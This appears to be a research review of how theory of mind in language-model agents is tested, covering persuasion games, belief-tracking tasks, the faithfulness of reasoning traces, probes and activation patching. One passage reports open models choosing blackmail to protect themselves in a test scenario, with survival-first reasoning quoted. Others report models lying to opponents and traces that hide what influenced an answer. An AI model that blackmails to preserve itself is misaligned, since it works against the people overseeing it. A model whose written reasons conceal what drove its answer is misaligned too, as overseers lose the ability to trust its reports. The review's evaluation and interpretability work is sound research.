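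De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new kind of theory of mind. They may be right, but the evidence is weak because the study used only 14 items and tested only one model both with and without reasoning.

An evaluator can alter the bus thread in the same way. Suppose A last looked at the street on Monday and the roadworks ended on Tuesday. A model asked what A believes on Thursday should answer that A thinks the roadworks are still going on. In the altered version, A rides down that street every morning and so has seen that the cones are gone. A model that has only learned the plot will give the same answer to both versions.

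### A game in which the agent has to ask

In a discussion, an agent must find out what another participant knows and wants, and then choose what to say. A model reading a story doesn't have to do either, because it only observes and the text contains everything it needs. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, introduced a game called MindGames that tests whether a model can do both.

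In one test, a persuader has eight messages to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal increases, decreases or doesn't affect three things, such as the speed of AI development, its safety and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine effects and can't lie about them, while the target doesn't know four. In the strictest version, the target is a bot that adds up the effects it knows according to its likes and dislikes, and picks the proposal with the highest total. It answers questions truthfully but volunteers nothing, and rhetoric doesn't sway it.

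In one game, the persuader wants proposal A, and the target initially prefers C. The target likes speed, safety and trust. The target doesn't know about the four effects marked with asterisks in the table. The other five effects are invented to complete the example.

| Proposal | Speed | Safety | Trust | Total at the start | Total after two facts | Total after all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
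| A | +1* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | +1* | 0 | +1* | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | −1* | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The persuader should reveal that A increases speed and that C reduces safety, which puts A ahead by 1 to 0. Revealing only one of these facts leaves A and C tied, and in a tie the bot keeps its earlier favourite. Revealing all four facts makes B the winner.

The facts a persuader should reveal depend on what the target knows and prefers. If the target disliked speed, telling it that A increases speed would make A less appealing. When the game hides the target's knowledge and preferences, the persuader has to ask about them first. A persuader who reveals facts at random wins at most 7.5% of the time.

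In their February 2026 study, Moore and colleagues tested o3 on three kinds of target and compared it with human persuaders. The table shows how often the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal.

| Target | Target's knowledge and preferences | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Bot | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned preferences | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
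| Person with assigned preferences | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own preferences | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with their own preferences | Shown | 94% | 54% |

Against the bot with hidden preferences, o3 revealed an average of 5.3 facts per game and asked 4.7 questions, while people revealed 2.5 and asked 6.1. In one game, o3 opened by praising its proposal because it would speed up AI development and raise public trust. It didn't ask how the bot felt about these effects until its fourth message, and then learned that the bot disliked both.

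Moore and colleagues propose that o3's associative style is enough when the target's preferences are on the screen, because o3 can match them to the facts. When the preferences are hidden, they argue, a persuader has to notice what it still needs to find out, and that requires the causal understanding that people have.

The human results fit this account less well. Someone with a causal model of the target should do at least as well when the target's preferences are visible, but people did slightly worse, by a margin that was not statistically significant. They also asked 3.4 questions per game when the answers were already on the screen. Some participants won every game, while others never won. Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants struggled with the instructions.

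### Other explanations for o3's failure

Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 may have failed for other reasons, such as weak planning over several steps, limited working memory or trouble keeping track of who knows what. A model trained mostly on cooperative conversation may also perform poorly with a partner that never volunteers information. GPT-4o sorted the persuaders' messages into facts and questions, and could have misclassified some.

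The 2025 study has evidence on this, but for an older model, o1-preview. The model won about 20% of standard games with hidden preferences. When the researchers included a successful game in its prompt, it won 60%. When it had to choose on each turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, in a fixed format, it won 80%, about as often as when the preferences were visible (78%).

These variants had only 20 games each, but the improvement is too large to be easily explained by chance. It suggests that o1-preview could use information about another party and that its main failing was not asking for it. Moore and colleagues argue that knowing to ask is itself an essential part of theory of mind. That is a fair point for a discussion, where nobody gives A a menu of moves. But an agent that doesn't think to ask is much easier to fix than one that can't use the answer. With the menu, GPT-4o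 and two Llama models asked more questions but won no more often.

### Persuading people without modelling them

When the targets were people, o3 did better than human persuaders, although its lead was statistically significant only when the preferences were visible. The 94% comes from just 18 games because Moore and colleagues excluded most of o3's games against people with their own preferences. In the excluded games, the target's first choice didn't match the preferences they had given in a survey. Targets made that choice before any persuasion, so o3's arguments can't have caused the exclusions.

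The facts o3 revealed explain little of this success. Moore and colleagues calculated what the bot would have chosen after the same conversations. When preferences were assigned and hidden, it would have picked o3's proposal in 2% of games, whereas people picked it in 51%.

That doesn't mean o3 fooled them. With assigned preferences, people almost never chose worse for themselves than the bot would have. In 20% of games, they chose a different proposal from the bot's with the same total. The bot keeps its first favourite in a tie, but a person may go along with the other player when they lose nothing by it. People also told o3 what they wanted without being asked, and it needed only 0.4 questions per game. Winning people over in a thread is therefore weak evidence that an agent has modelled them.

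### Ask, tell or pass

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) made asking an explicit option from the start. The model and a teammate, B, play against C and D. The model reads a description of people entering and leaving a room and moving objects between a bag, a box and a basket. It then learns which player will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before the answer, the model may ask or tell a player something, with a half-point penalty, or pass without penalty.

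The game tests four abilities. In each, a model that always acts or always passes will be right half the time.

| Ability | When the model should act | When it should pass |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing its own ignorance | It must answer, but left the room while others stayed: ask B | It must answer and saw everything |
| Recognizing what B knows | B must answer, but left before the contents changed: tell B | B must answer and saw everything |
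| Telling B's true beliefs from false ones | B left and is now wrong: tell B | B left but is still right |
| Telling a teammate from an opponent | B has or needs the information: ask or tell B | The other party is an opponent (a lie also counts as correct) |

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 and ten people recruited from Slack channels on AI alignment. The people did well on every task. Without reasoning, the most recent models matched them at judging what others knew and believed, but no model did much better than chance at recognizing its own ignorance. With reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on all four abilities. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 90% on B's knowledge, so Ackerman's claim that models released before mid-2025 failed every task without reasoning is too strong.

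A typical failure came in a very simple scenario. C puts an apple in the box, the model leaves the room while the others stay, and the model must then name the contents of the box. GPT-5 passed without reasoning. With reasoning, it failed because it noted that the others could have moved the apple, so it asked B.

Passing can be the better move here because of how the game is scored. If the model asks, it gets one point minus half a point, or 0.5. If it passes, its expected score is the probability that the apple is still in the box. A model that puts that probability at 70% should pass and expect 0.7. Asking is better only if the probability is below 50%, but Ackerman always counted asking as the correct move.

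A control experiment answers most of this objection. Ackerman had six models say, without reasoning first, whether they knew for certain what the container held and whether B did. The prices don't affect the answer to either question. The models were right 61.5% of the time about themselves and 95.0% of the time about B, so the weakness seems real, at least in models that must answer immediately.

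This matters for agents that read a thread only when a scheduler wakes them, because they are always in the position of the player who has left the room. If A read on Monday that there were roadworks and somebody asks about them on Thursday, A should check or say that its information is three days old.

Reasoning helped most when the right move was to say nothing. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 gave up half a point to tell B about an orange that B had seen someone put in the bag. Models trained to be helpful may share information by default, in which case such mistakes are weak evidence of whether they know what B believes. Reasoning also made models more willing to lie to opponents, which requires a similar understanding of what others believe. The newest versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than earlier ones.

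### Adding events without adding changes of belief

A long story can confuse even a model that tracks beliefs well. To separate the difficulty of length from the difficulty of tracking beliefs, Ackerman made two kinds of harder story. One kind had more events but no more changes in what anyone knew or believed, for instance because people moved irrelevant objects. The other had more changes of belief but the same number of events as its control. For example, if B leaves while the apple is in the bag, B's belief becomes false when somebody moves the apple to the box, and true again when they move it back.

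When the models answered without reasoning, extra events had small and inconsistent effects, but extra changes of belief made the models less accurate at judging B's knowledge and beliefs. Ackerman takes this as suggestive evidence that the models tracked beliefs and had limited capacity to do so.

A shortcut could produce the same pattern. A model that follows the rule "something moved while B was away, so tell B" will be right when the apple moves once and wrong when it moves back. It would also ignore irrelevant objects, provided it looks only at the container in question. An evaluator could check for this by comparing stories in which the apple moves two, three and four times. The shortcut predicts errors only when the apple ends up where B last saw it, while limited capacity predicts more errors as the moves add up, wherever the apple ends up. (Finding out which of these a model uses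 internally requires looking at its computation.)

### Knowing what someone believes and using it

Ackerman's controls also showed that models answered questions about beliefs better than they acted on them. In 99.7% of cases, the same six models, still without reasoning, named the object that B wrongly expected in the container. Yet a largely overlapping group of models averaged only 64.3% when they had to decide whether B needed to be told. That group's average rose to 97.4% when a list of who knew what replaced the story. The weakest models did not consistently improve with the list, so using knowledge about others to choose the right move is a separate skill that some of them lack.

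*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, October 2026) examines this gap in three small open models. One of its benchmarks, SimpleToM, has three questions about each story. In an invented example, a passenger is waiting at a stop that the bus no longer serves, and the notice is on the far side of the shelter. The questions would be whether the passenger knows about the change, whether the passenger will keep waiting or walk to the next stop, and whether it is reasonable to keep waiting.

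Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the questions about mental states correctly, but only 28.9% of those about behaviour and 26.2% of those about whether the behaviour was reasonable. Each question has two options, so guessing would give 50%. Scores this far below chance mean the model was making a systematic mistake, probably predicting that people would act on facts they didn't know. Its overall score of 51.5% doesn't show that it recognised mental states almost perfectly but applied that knowledge poorly.

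A reminder of the character's mental state raised Llama's score on behaviour to 63.2%. Brief extra training on answered questions from the same scenario, combined with the reminder, raised it to 69.7%. Much of the relevant knowledge was evidently already in the model but unused. When the prompt instead contained answered questions as examples, Llama's score on behaviour rose to 66.0%, but its score on whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

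The gap also depends on the benchmark. For the three models, it was between 21 and 72 points on SimpleToM but at most 8.5 points on OpenToM. On another benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B did better at applying mental states than at identifying them. Saxena and colleagues recommend reporting the two abilities separately. A forked test could measure both in the bus thread. One branch would ask A whether B knows about the council's notice. The other would have A write to B and check whether A explains the notice or assumes that B has read it.

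### What newer models can do

GPT-5 has since done well on two other tasks that require acting on a model of another mind. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to create beliefs in simulated characters by moving people and objects. For example, to make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, a model can bring both of them there, send Liam away and then move Ava out.

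GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, though its results depended more than theirs on the story's setting. On tasks about false beliefs, GPT-5 did about as well when it had to act as when it only had to answer questions about equivalent stories, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did far worse when it had to act. The gap that Saxena and colleagues found in small models therefore doesn't have to persist in larger ones.

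Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used strategy games in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. In one, the player is an employee who repeatedly chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer is a program that adapts to its estimate of what the employee expects. GPT-5 earned about as much as people in this game, and it did better than people in a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication.

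Higher earnings don't prove that a model understands its opponent. In the same study, Sohail and colleagues had some models predict the employer's move before choosing their own. This raised DeepSeek's average payoff from 18.0 to 25.1, although its predictions were no better than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance. The prompt may have helped by making the models switch more often between working and shirking, since groups that switched more tended to earn more. Better foresight is a more plausible explanation for GPT-4.1, whose predictions beat chance.

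### Why o3 failed where other reasoning models succeeded

The studies seem to disagree about reasoning models, since o3 almost always failed in MindGames when preferences were hidden, while the best models in Ackerman's game were nearly perfect. The table compares how the agent learns about the other party in each task.

| Task | Where the agent finds the other party's knowledge or aims | Result with reasoning | People |
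|---|---|---|---|
| MindGames against the bot, preferences shown (Moore and colleagues) | In the prompt | o3: 65% | 22% |
| MindGames against the bot, preferences hidden (Moore and colleagues) | Only by asking | o3: 6% | 29% |
| Ask, tell or pass, B's beliefs (Ackerman) | In the story | Best models nearly perfect | High |
| Creating beliefs (Slater and colleagues) | In the results of its own actions | GPT-5: about 80% | Lower than GPT-5 |
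| Inspection game (Sohail and colleagues) | In the opponent's past moves | GPT-5: similar to people | Similar to GPT-5 |

Only MindGames with hidden preferences requires the agent to get the information it needs through conversation. In the other tasks, that information is already in the text or appears there during play, so a model with a reasoning trace can work through it step by step. Ackerman's game also requires the model to notice when it doesn't know something, but it lists asking as a possible move and states what the model gives up by asking. This format is close to the one in which o1-preview won 80% of its games.

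The age of the models may matter just as much. Moore and colleagues used a version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, whereas the newest models Ackerman tested came out around the beginning of 2026, and models have improved a great deal since o3. There appear to be no published MindGames results for anything newer than o3, so its 6% shouldn't be taken to describe current agents. GPT-5's results on other tasks make an improvement plausible, but those tasks didn't require it to ask anyone anything.

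Running a current model on MindGames with hidden preferences, both in free conversation and with a menu of moves, would distinguish between these explanations. If the model wins in both formats, o3 failed because it is an older model. If it wins only with the menu, it can use what it learns about others but doesn't ask for that information unprompted. If it fails in both but still wins when the preferences are visible, it most likely has trouble choosing useful questions and combining the answers over several turns.

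The same test can take place in the bus thread. Suppose A has to persuade B to sign a letter to the council. In some copies of the thread, B cares about punctuality and doesn't know that the diversion is still in place. In others, B knows this but worries that the council will raise fares. B answers questions honestly but volunteers nothing. If A has a causal model of B, it should ask questions before it argues, and then mention the diversion only if B doesn't know it's still in place. The evaluator should score A's questions and choice of argument separately from whether B signs, since a cooperative B might sign anyway.

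## Checking written reasons and internal computation

Suppose A asks B questions first and mentions the diversion only when B doesn't know about it. A may have worked out what B believes, or it may have learned a rule that produces the same replies, such as "tell people whatever they say they haven't heard". An evaluator can rule out this rule by changing the thread again, but they can only test the rules they have thought of. Behaviour is also ambiguous when A joins a majority, because an agent that has been persuaded and one that is only going along can post the same sentence.

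Researchers can also look for evidence in a model's reasoning trace and in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The trace is easy to read but may omit whatever produced the answer. The activations do produce the answer, but interpreting them requires special tools, and outsiders can usually inspect them only in open models.

### Testing whether a stated reason made a difference

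Suppose A writes "The works ended on Tuesday, so they can't explain Thursday" in its trace and then concedes. An evaluator can change "Tuesday" to "Friday", let the model continue from there and see whether it still concedes.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, showed that text in a reasoning trace can change a model's answer. They inserted reasons into the traces of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B. For example, the models almost always included Einstein when asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The researchers then started the trace with a reason to leave him out, either a plausible one (pseudoscientists had misused his name) or an absurd one (he was human, and the model hated humans). Across 50 such questions, the share of lists that included the expected item fell from above 99% to between 7% and 44%.

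The models seldom admitted this when asked why they had left the item out. They cited the inserted text in 1% to 18% of replies when the reason was absurd, and in 14% to 71% when it was plausible. These rates are probably too low for DeepSeek-R1, because the number of follow-up questions implies that the researchers also asked about lists that still included the item. With plausible reasons, 44% of DeepSeek-R1's lists still included it. If no replies about those lists cited the reason, the model cited it in about 63% of the cases where it had left the item out, rather than the published 35%.

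Inserting a reason into a trace shows whether the trace can affect the model's answer, but not whether the model's own reasons do. Deleting one of the model's own sentences is a more direct test, but the model may make the same point again later. To avoid this, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, had the model rewrite its trace many times from the sentence in question and kept only the versions in which the point never came back. If A concedes in 90% of its original runs and in 88% of the runs without the point about Tuesday, the sentence made little difference. If A concedes in only 30% of the runs without it, the concession depended on that point.

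One experiment edited the reasoning of four open models in a scenario where a model can blackmail somebody to protect itself. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were easy to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that set out the plan had more effect. Inserting handwritten sentences also had little effect, but sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated itself sometimes stopped the blackmail completely. An evaluator who writes a new reason into an agent's trace and sees no change may therefore have shown only that the agent ignores text it wouldn't have written.

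The sentences that matter are hard to identify just by reading them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that the text alone indicated the important steps reasonably well when the final answer was wrong, but hardly at all when it was right.

### How often traces omit an influence

A trace can also leave out something that affected the answer. To measure this, researchers add a hint to a question, select the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and check whether the trace acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Rates were lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and to the wish to agree with a user (53.9%), the two kinds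 that matter most in a discussion. The exact figures depend on the scoring method, as three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

Whether a trace records an influence also depends on where the information came from. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open models the same statement of a user's preference, either in the user's message or as a tool result. Among answers that followed the preference, every model's trace was less likely to record the decision to follow it when it had come from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models to attribute information to its source did not reliably help. An agent on a forum reads other participants' posts through tools, so its trace may be an especially poor record of who influenced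 it.

Hints that go unmentioned in a model's written reasoning seem to influence its answer gradually. Macar and colleagues took reasoning traces that ended in the hinted answer but contained no mention of the hint, and copied their opening sentences into prompts without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump. The word "Wait", which often marks reconsideration, was 30% less common in traces written with a hint.

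Agent C's remark that nobody believes agent A may have affected A even if A's reasoning trace credits agent B's dates and never mentions the remark. The evaluator can check by deleting the remark and running the thread again, a test that doesn't depend on the trace being accurate.

### How a probe reads activations

A probe is a small program that predicts a fact from a model's activations. To build one for the bus thread, an evaluator writes several hundred threads in which the roadworks either were or weren't under way on the day of the delay. The model reads each thread, and the evaluator saves its activations at one layer and one token as a list of numbers, h. A fitting procedure then finds weights w and a constant b that best predict the right label:

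P(works under way) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Suppose h has only two numbers, 2 and −1, rather than the thousands in a real list. If the weights are 1 and 0.5 and b is −0.5, then w·h + b = 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the probability is 73%. The last step is to test the probe on new threads, preferably with different wording, because it may have learned an accidental feature of the examples.

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) used a probe to recover the answer suggested by a hint from activations at the end of traces that never mentioned the hint. The probe also worked when the model had not followed the hint.

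In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested whether probes could read information from a model's activations and whether the model used that information in its answers. The test covered six small Pythia models, each saved at eight points in training. The probes read the information almost perfectly from the first point. But when Xun pushed the activations along the direction the probe had read, this had no clear effect on the answers in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage. Xun pushed at only one place in the network, so the models may have used the information in some other form.

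The evaluator can also remove the information the probe uses and check whether A's answers change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this method, called amnesic probing. In the example, the evaluator subtracts 1.2 times the weights from h, which leaves 0.8 and −1.6. This makes w·h zero, so the probe can no longer distinguish the two kinds of thread. If A's answers stay the same, they did not depend on the information in that form.

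### Replacing activations with those from a matched thread

Activation patching tests use more directly, by copying activations from one run into another. The Tuesday and Friday versions of B's message already form a suitable pair, and the test takes three runs:

1. Run the Tuesday thread and save the activations at one layer and token. A concedes.
2. Run the Friday thread normally. A keeps its explanation.
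3. Run the Friday thread again, but overwrite the activations at that layer and token with the saved ones, and let the model compute the rest as usual.

If A concedes in the third run, the copied activations carried date information that A's answer depends on. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) illustrates the method with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", where a successful patch moves the second answer from Rome towards Paris. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes between the two directions of copying. Copying from the Tuesday run into the Friday run shows which activations are sufficient to produce the concession, while copying from Friday into Tuesday shows which are necessary for it.

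The evaluator should also copy activations at an unrelated token to check that the disturbance alone doesn't change the answer. The choice of layer matters, because overwriting the activations at "Friday" in the earliest layers does little more than change the word.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compares patching with editing the trace. Qwen3-4B had to follow chains of two to six made-up facts and write down each step. Editing a step in the text changed the final answer to the one the edit implied in 88.2% of cases. Patching the step's activations did so in 76.9%, compared with 11.3% for patches at random positions. The paper concludes that text editing overstates how much answers depend on written steps, perhaps because the model rereads the altered text and follows it. But patching the original fact in the prompt worked in only 83%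 of cases, so about half of the gap could come from the limits of patching.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its written steps, and its reliance fell further on longer chains. Patching changed its answer as predicted in 68% of cases with two steps and 30% with six.

### Outdated beliefs, photographs and computer programs

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, November 2026) used patching to investigate how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct passes false-belief tests, a question that behavioural results had left open. In one of the stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane, and the model must say where Alice would look for it. In the matched version, Alice sees Bob move the truck.

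They wrote two more sets of prompts with the same structure but no beliefs. In one, somebody photographs the truck before or after it moves, and the question is where the truck appears in the photograph. The other uses short Python programs. If a program copies a list and then changes the original, the copy keeps the old value, but if it only gives the list a second name, both names show the new value. In all three sets, a belief, photograph or variable represents the situation either before or after the change.

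Language models pass information between tokens through components called attention heads, and this model has 1,920 of them. The researchers patched the output of each head in turn at the last token of the prompt and measured how far this moved the model towards the other answer. In some pairs of prompts, they swapped the locations so that the correct answer stayed the same and the only relevant difference was whether the belief was out of date. In other pairs, only the correct answer differed.

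Heads in layers 29 to 35 registered whether the belief had diverged from reality, and a largely separate group in layers 36 to 46 retrieved the answer. When both features differed between the prompts, the effects across all heads closely matched the sum of the two separate patterns (correlation 0.98). Gemma-2-27B-it showed the same division.

The divergence heads were also much the same in the other two tasks. The pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and at 0.90 with the one for Python. To test whether the tasks shared a signal, the researchers took the average difference in 22 of these heads between outdated and up-to-date photographs, and added it to the same heads while the model read a story about beliefs. This moved the model towards the other answer by 23.2 logits more than random changes of the same size. (A logit is a unit of the score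 behind a token's probability, and a shift of one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.) The difference taken from belief stories moved it by 20.9 and the one from Python by 15.6. The signals transferred less well to Python prompts, where those from beliefs and photographs had 36% and 39% of the effect of Python's own.

These results count against the idea that the model recites a memorized story about Sally, because such a story would not help with a Python list. The photograph results alone would be weaker evidence, because psychologists have used false-photograph tests since at least 1990 and the model may have read about those too. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that some template could still cover all three tasks, though it would have to be very abstract.

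The same results count against a mechanism that deals only with minds, because a photograph has no beliefs. In people, one brain region responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, and many researchers take this as evidence of a mechanism specifically for reasoning about minds. The study found nothing similar in the model, but it patched attention heads only at the last token, so it would have missed any belief-specific processing at earlier tokens.

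*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) offers independent support from three models with about 3 billion parameters. The researchers found a small set of directions in the activations that controls whether a model reports an object's real colour or its colour in a context such as a painting. Directions trained on one context also worked for others, including beliefs, the past and hypothetical situations.

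A general mechanism of this kind can still be part of a causal model of other participants. In the bus thread, A could use the same computation for a council web page nobody has updated since Monday and for B, who hasn't looked at the street since then. But A also has to keep B's outdated information separate from C's. Each story in Sahin and colleagues' study had one outdated representation and two possible answers, so the results don't show whether the model can do this.

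### What agents represent after they join a majority

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) studied agents that had just given in to a majority. They first tried to read each agent's own multiple-choice answer from its activations, but the method failed a basic check. When a coordinator ordered agents to report a particular letter whatever they thought, the method never ranked an agent's own answer first in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who skipped this check might have concluded that every agent had been sincerely persuaded.

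They then looked in the agent's activations for a premise that nobody mentions. An agent completes a statement such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". After it answers Madrid, three scripted peers say Rome, and the agent answers again. Spain never appears in the conversation, so any trace of it must come from the agent's own computation. The Jacobian lens turns activations in the middle layers into a ranking of words that the model is disposed to produce. The reading is the share of cases in which the unstated premise ranks among the top 100, minus the same share for an unrelated control. The table shows this reading for agents that adopted the peers' answer, and the last column shows it for agents that a coordinator had ordered to give the wrong answer.

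| Model | Gave in | Reading | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Reading, earlier answer hidden | Reading when ordered to answer wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 | 0.00 |

In three of the four models, agents that gave in still represented the unstated premise well above the control. Almost none of these agents gave in on questions about capitals, so the result comes from other questions, such as which country a person was born in, where the unstated premise is the city of birth. An agent could have worked back to the premise from its own earlier answer, so the researchers also hid that answer. The premise was then readable in all four models.

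A question might bring its premise to mind by association, as the Sagrada Familia brings Spain to mind, and the control has no such link to the question. The last column is evidence against this explanation in three models, because the reading nearly vanished even though the question was the same. It also shows that a low reading doesn't mean an agent was persuaded, since those agents were only following instructions.

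Ni and Zou tested whether the premise still mattered by strengthening its direction in the activations of agents that had given in. At the best strength, Qwen3.5-4B returned to its original answer in 41% of cases, compared with 8% for a control premise. For Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%, and chance could explain much of the difference. The intervention had little effect on the other two models.

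"Dissent" is therefore a strong word for the result, and Ni and Zou say that representing a premise is different from believing it. The peers disputed the answer but not the premise, so an agent could keep the premise and still defer to them about the answer. But the result does show that we can learn little about what else changed inside the agents by counting how many changed their answer. A similar test of the bus thread would need a premise that nobody has stated, because finding "roadworks" in A's activations might show only that A has read the word.

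### Tracing a peer's influence through the model

In *Who Convinced Whom?* (October 2026), Batra, Thukral and colleagues traced how peers' messages influenced Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Three copies of a model debated 2,400 questions, and in a control condition each copy reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds.

Attention heads can use a message only by attending to its tokens, so the researchers blocked every later token from attending to the messages of peers who disagreed. Measured against replacing those messages with neutral text, the block removed 80% of the peers' influence in Qwen, 132% in Llama and 117% in Gemma. Figures above 100% mean that the block moved the model further from the peers' answer than the neutral text did, so the two methods aren't quite equivalent. As a control, the researchers blocked an equally long part of the agent's own earlier response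 in Qwen and Gemma, which increased the peers' influence.

Qwen's remaining 20% probably came through its 24 layers that carry information forward without ordinary attention. In the other two models, a message has almost no way to reach the answer except through attention, so a complete block had to remove nearly all of its influence. The experiment confirms that the message reaches the answer this way, but it can't show what in the message was persuasive. An evaluator could learn more by blocking only the words that give B's dates and, in a separate run, only C's remark about A.

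In another test, the researchers compared parts of the peers' messages. In Qwen, the reasoning moved the decision by 1.31 logits and the final-answer lines alone moved it by 0.59. But the reasoning may also have named the answer, so the 1.31 figure probably overstates the effect of the arguments.

A further test made agents answer right after reading what their peers wrote, before writing any reasoning of their own. Among agents that went on to change their answer, this immediate response already matched the new answer in 65% of cases for Qwen, 52% for Llama and 49% for Gemma. When agents reconsidered alone, the figures were 22%, 35% and 13%. Much of the reasoning they wrote after reading their peers therefore defended a choice they had already made. Such an early choice isn't necessarily capitulation, because a model can take in a good argument while reading it, as a person can.

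Again, the fact that information could be read from a model's activations was a poor guide to whether the model used it. A probe on Qwen's activations could distinguish peers described as professors from those described as ordinary members of the public (0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But changing that description moved the decision by only 0.08 logits, while changing the peer's stated track record from poor to strong moved it by 0.56. Track record had more influence than status in all three models, which is sensible if the record is accurate.

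### From small open models to frontier agents

Trace studies have covered some very large models, up to 1.6 trillion parameters in Gema and colleagues' study, but most activation studies used models with 27 billion parameters or fewer. One exception is *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which probed DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B. On easier questions, the probe could predict the final answer long before a reader of the trace could. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's activations and trace moved towards the answer at about the same rate, while GPT-OSS-120B still showed some gap between the two. Early commitment therefore also occurs in large models, but it depends on how much work the question requires.

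The results don't change consistently with model size. Answers depended more on the written steps in Qwen3-4B than in Qwen3-1.7B, but the lag between readable and usable information in Xun's models did not shrink as the models got larger. The tasks also differ from ordinary agent work. Ni and Zou's agents gave short answers with no reasoning trace, and Sahin and colleagues' stories were only a few sentences long. A frontier agent may write pages of reasoning about a thread with dozens of messages. While reasoning, it could notice that the majority's answer is wrong and drop that answer before posting.

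An outside evaluator can run the Tuesday and Friday threads on a closed model, but usually only the model's developer can patch its activations. The evaluator can instead patch an open model that receives the same instructions, tools and threads. If the two models behave alike, it is reasonable to guess that the closed model uses the same mechanism, but its developer would have to run the same patches to confirm this.
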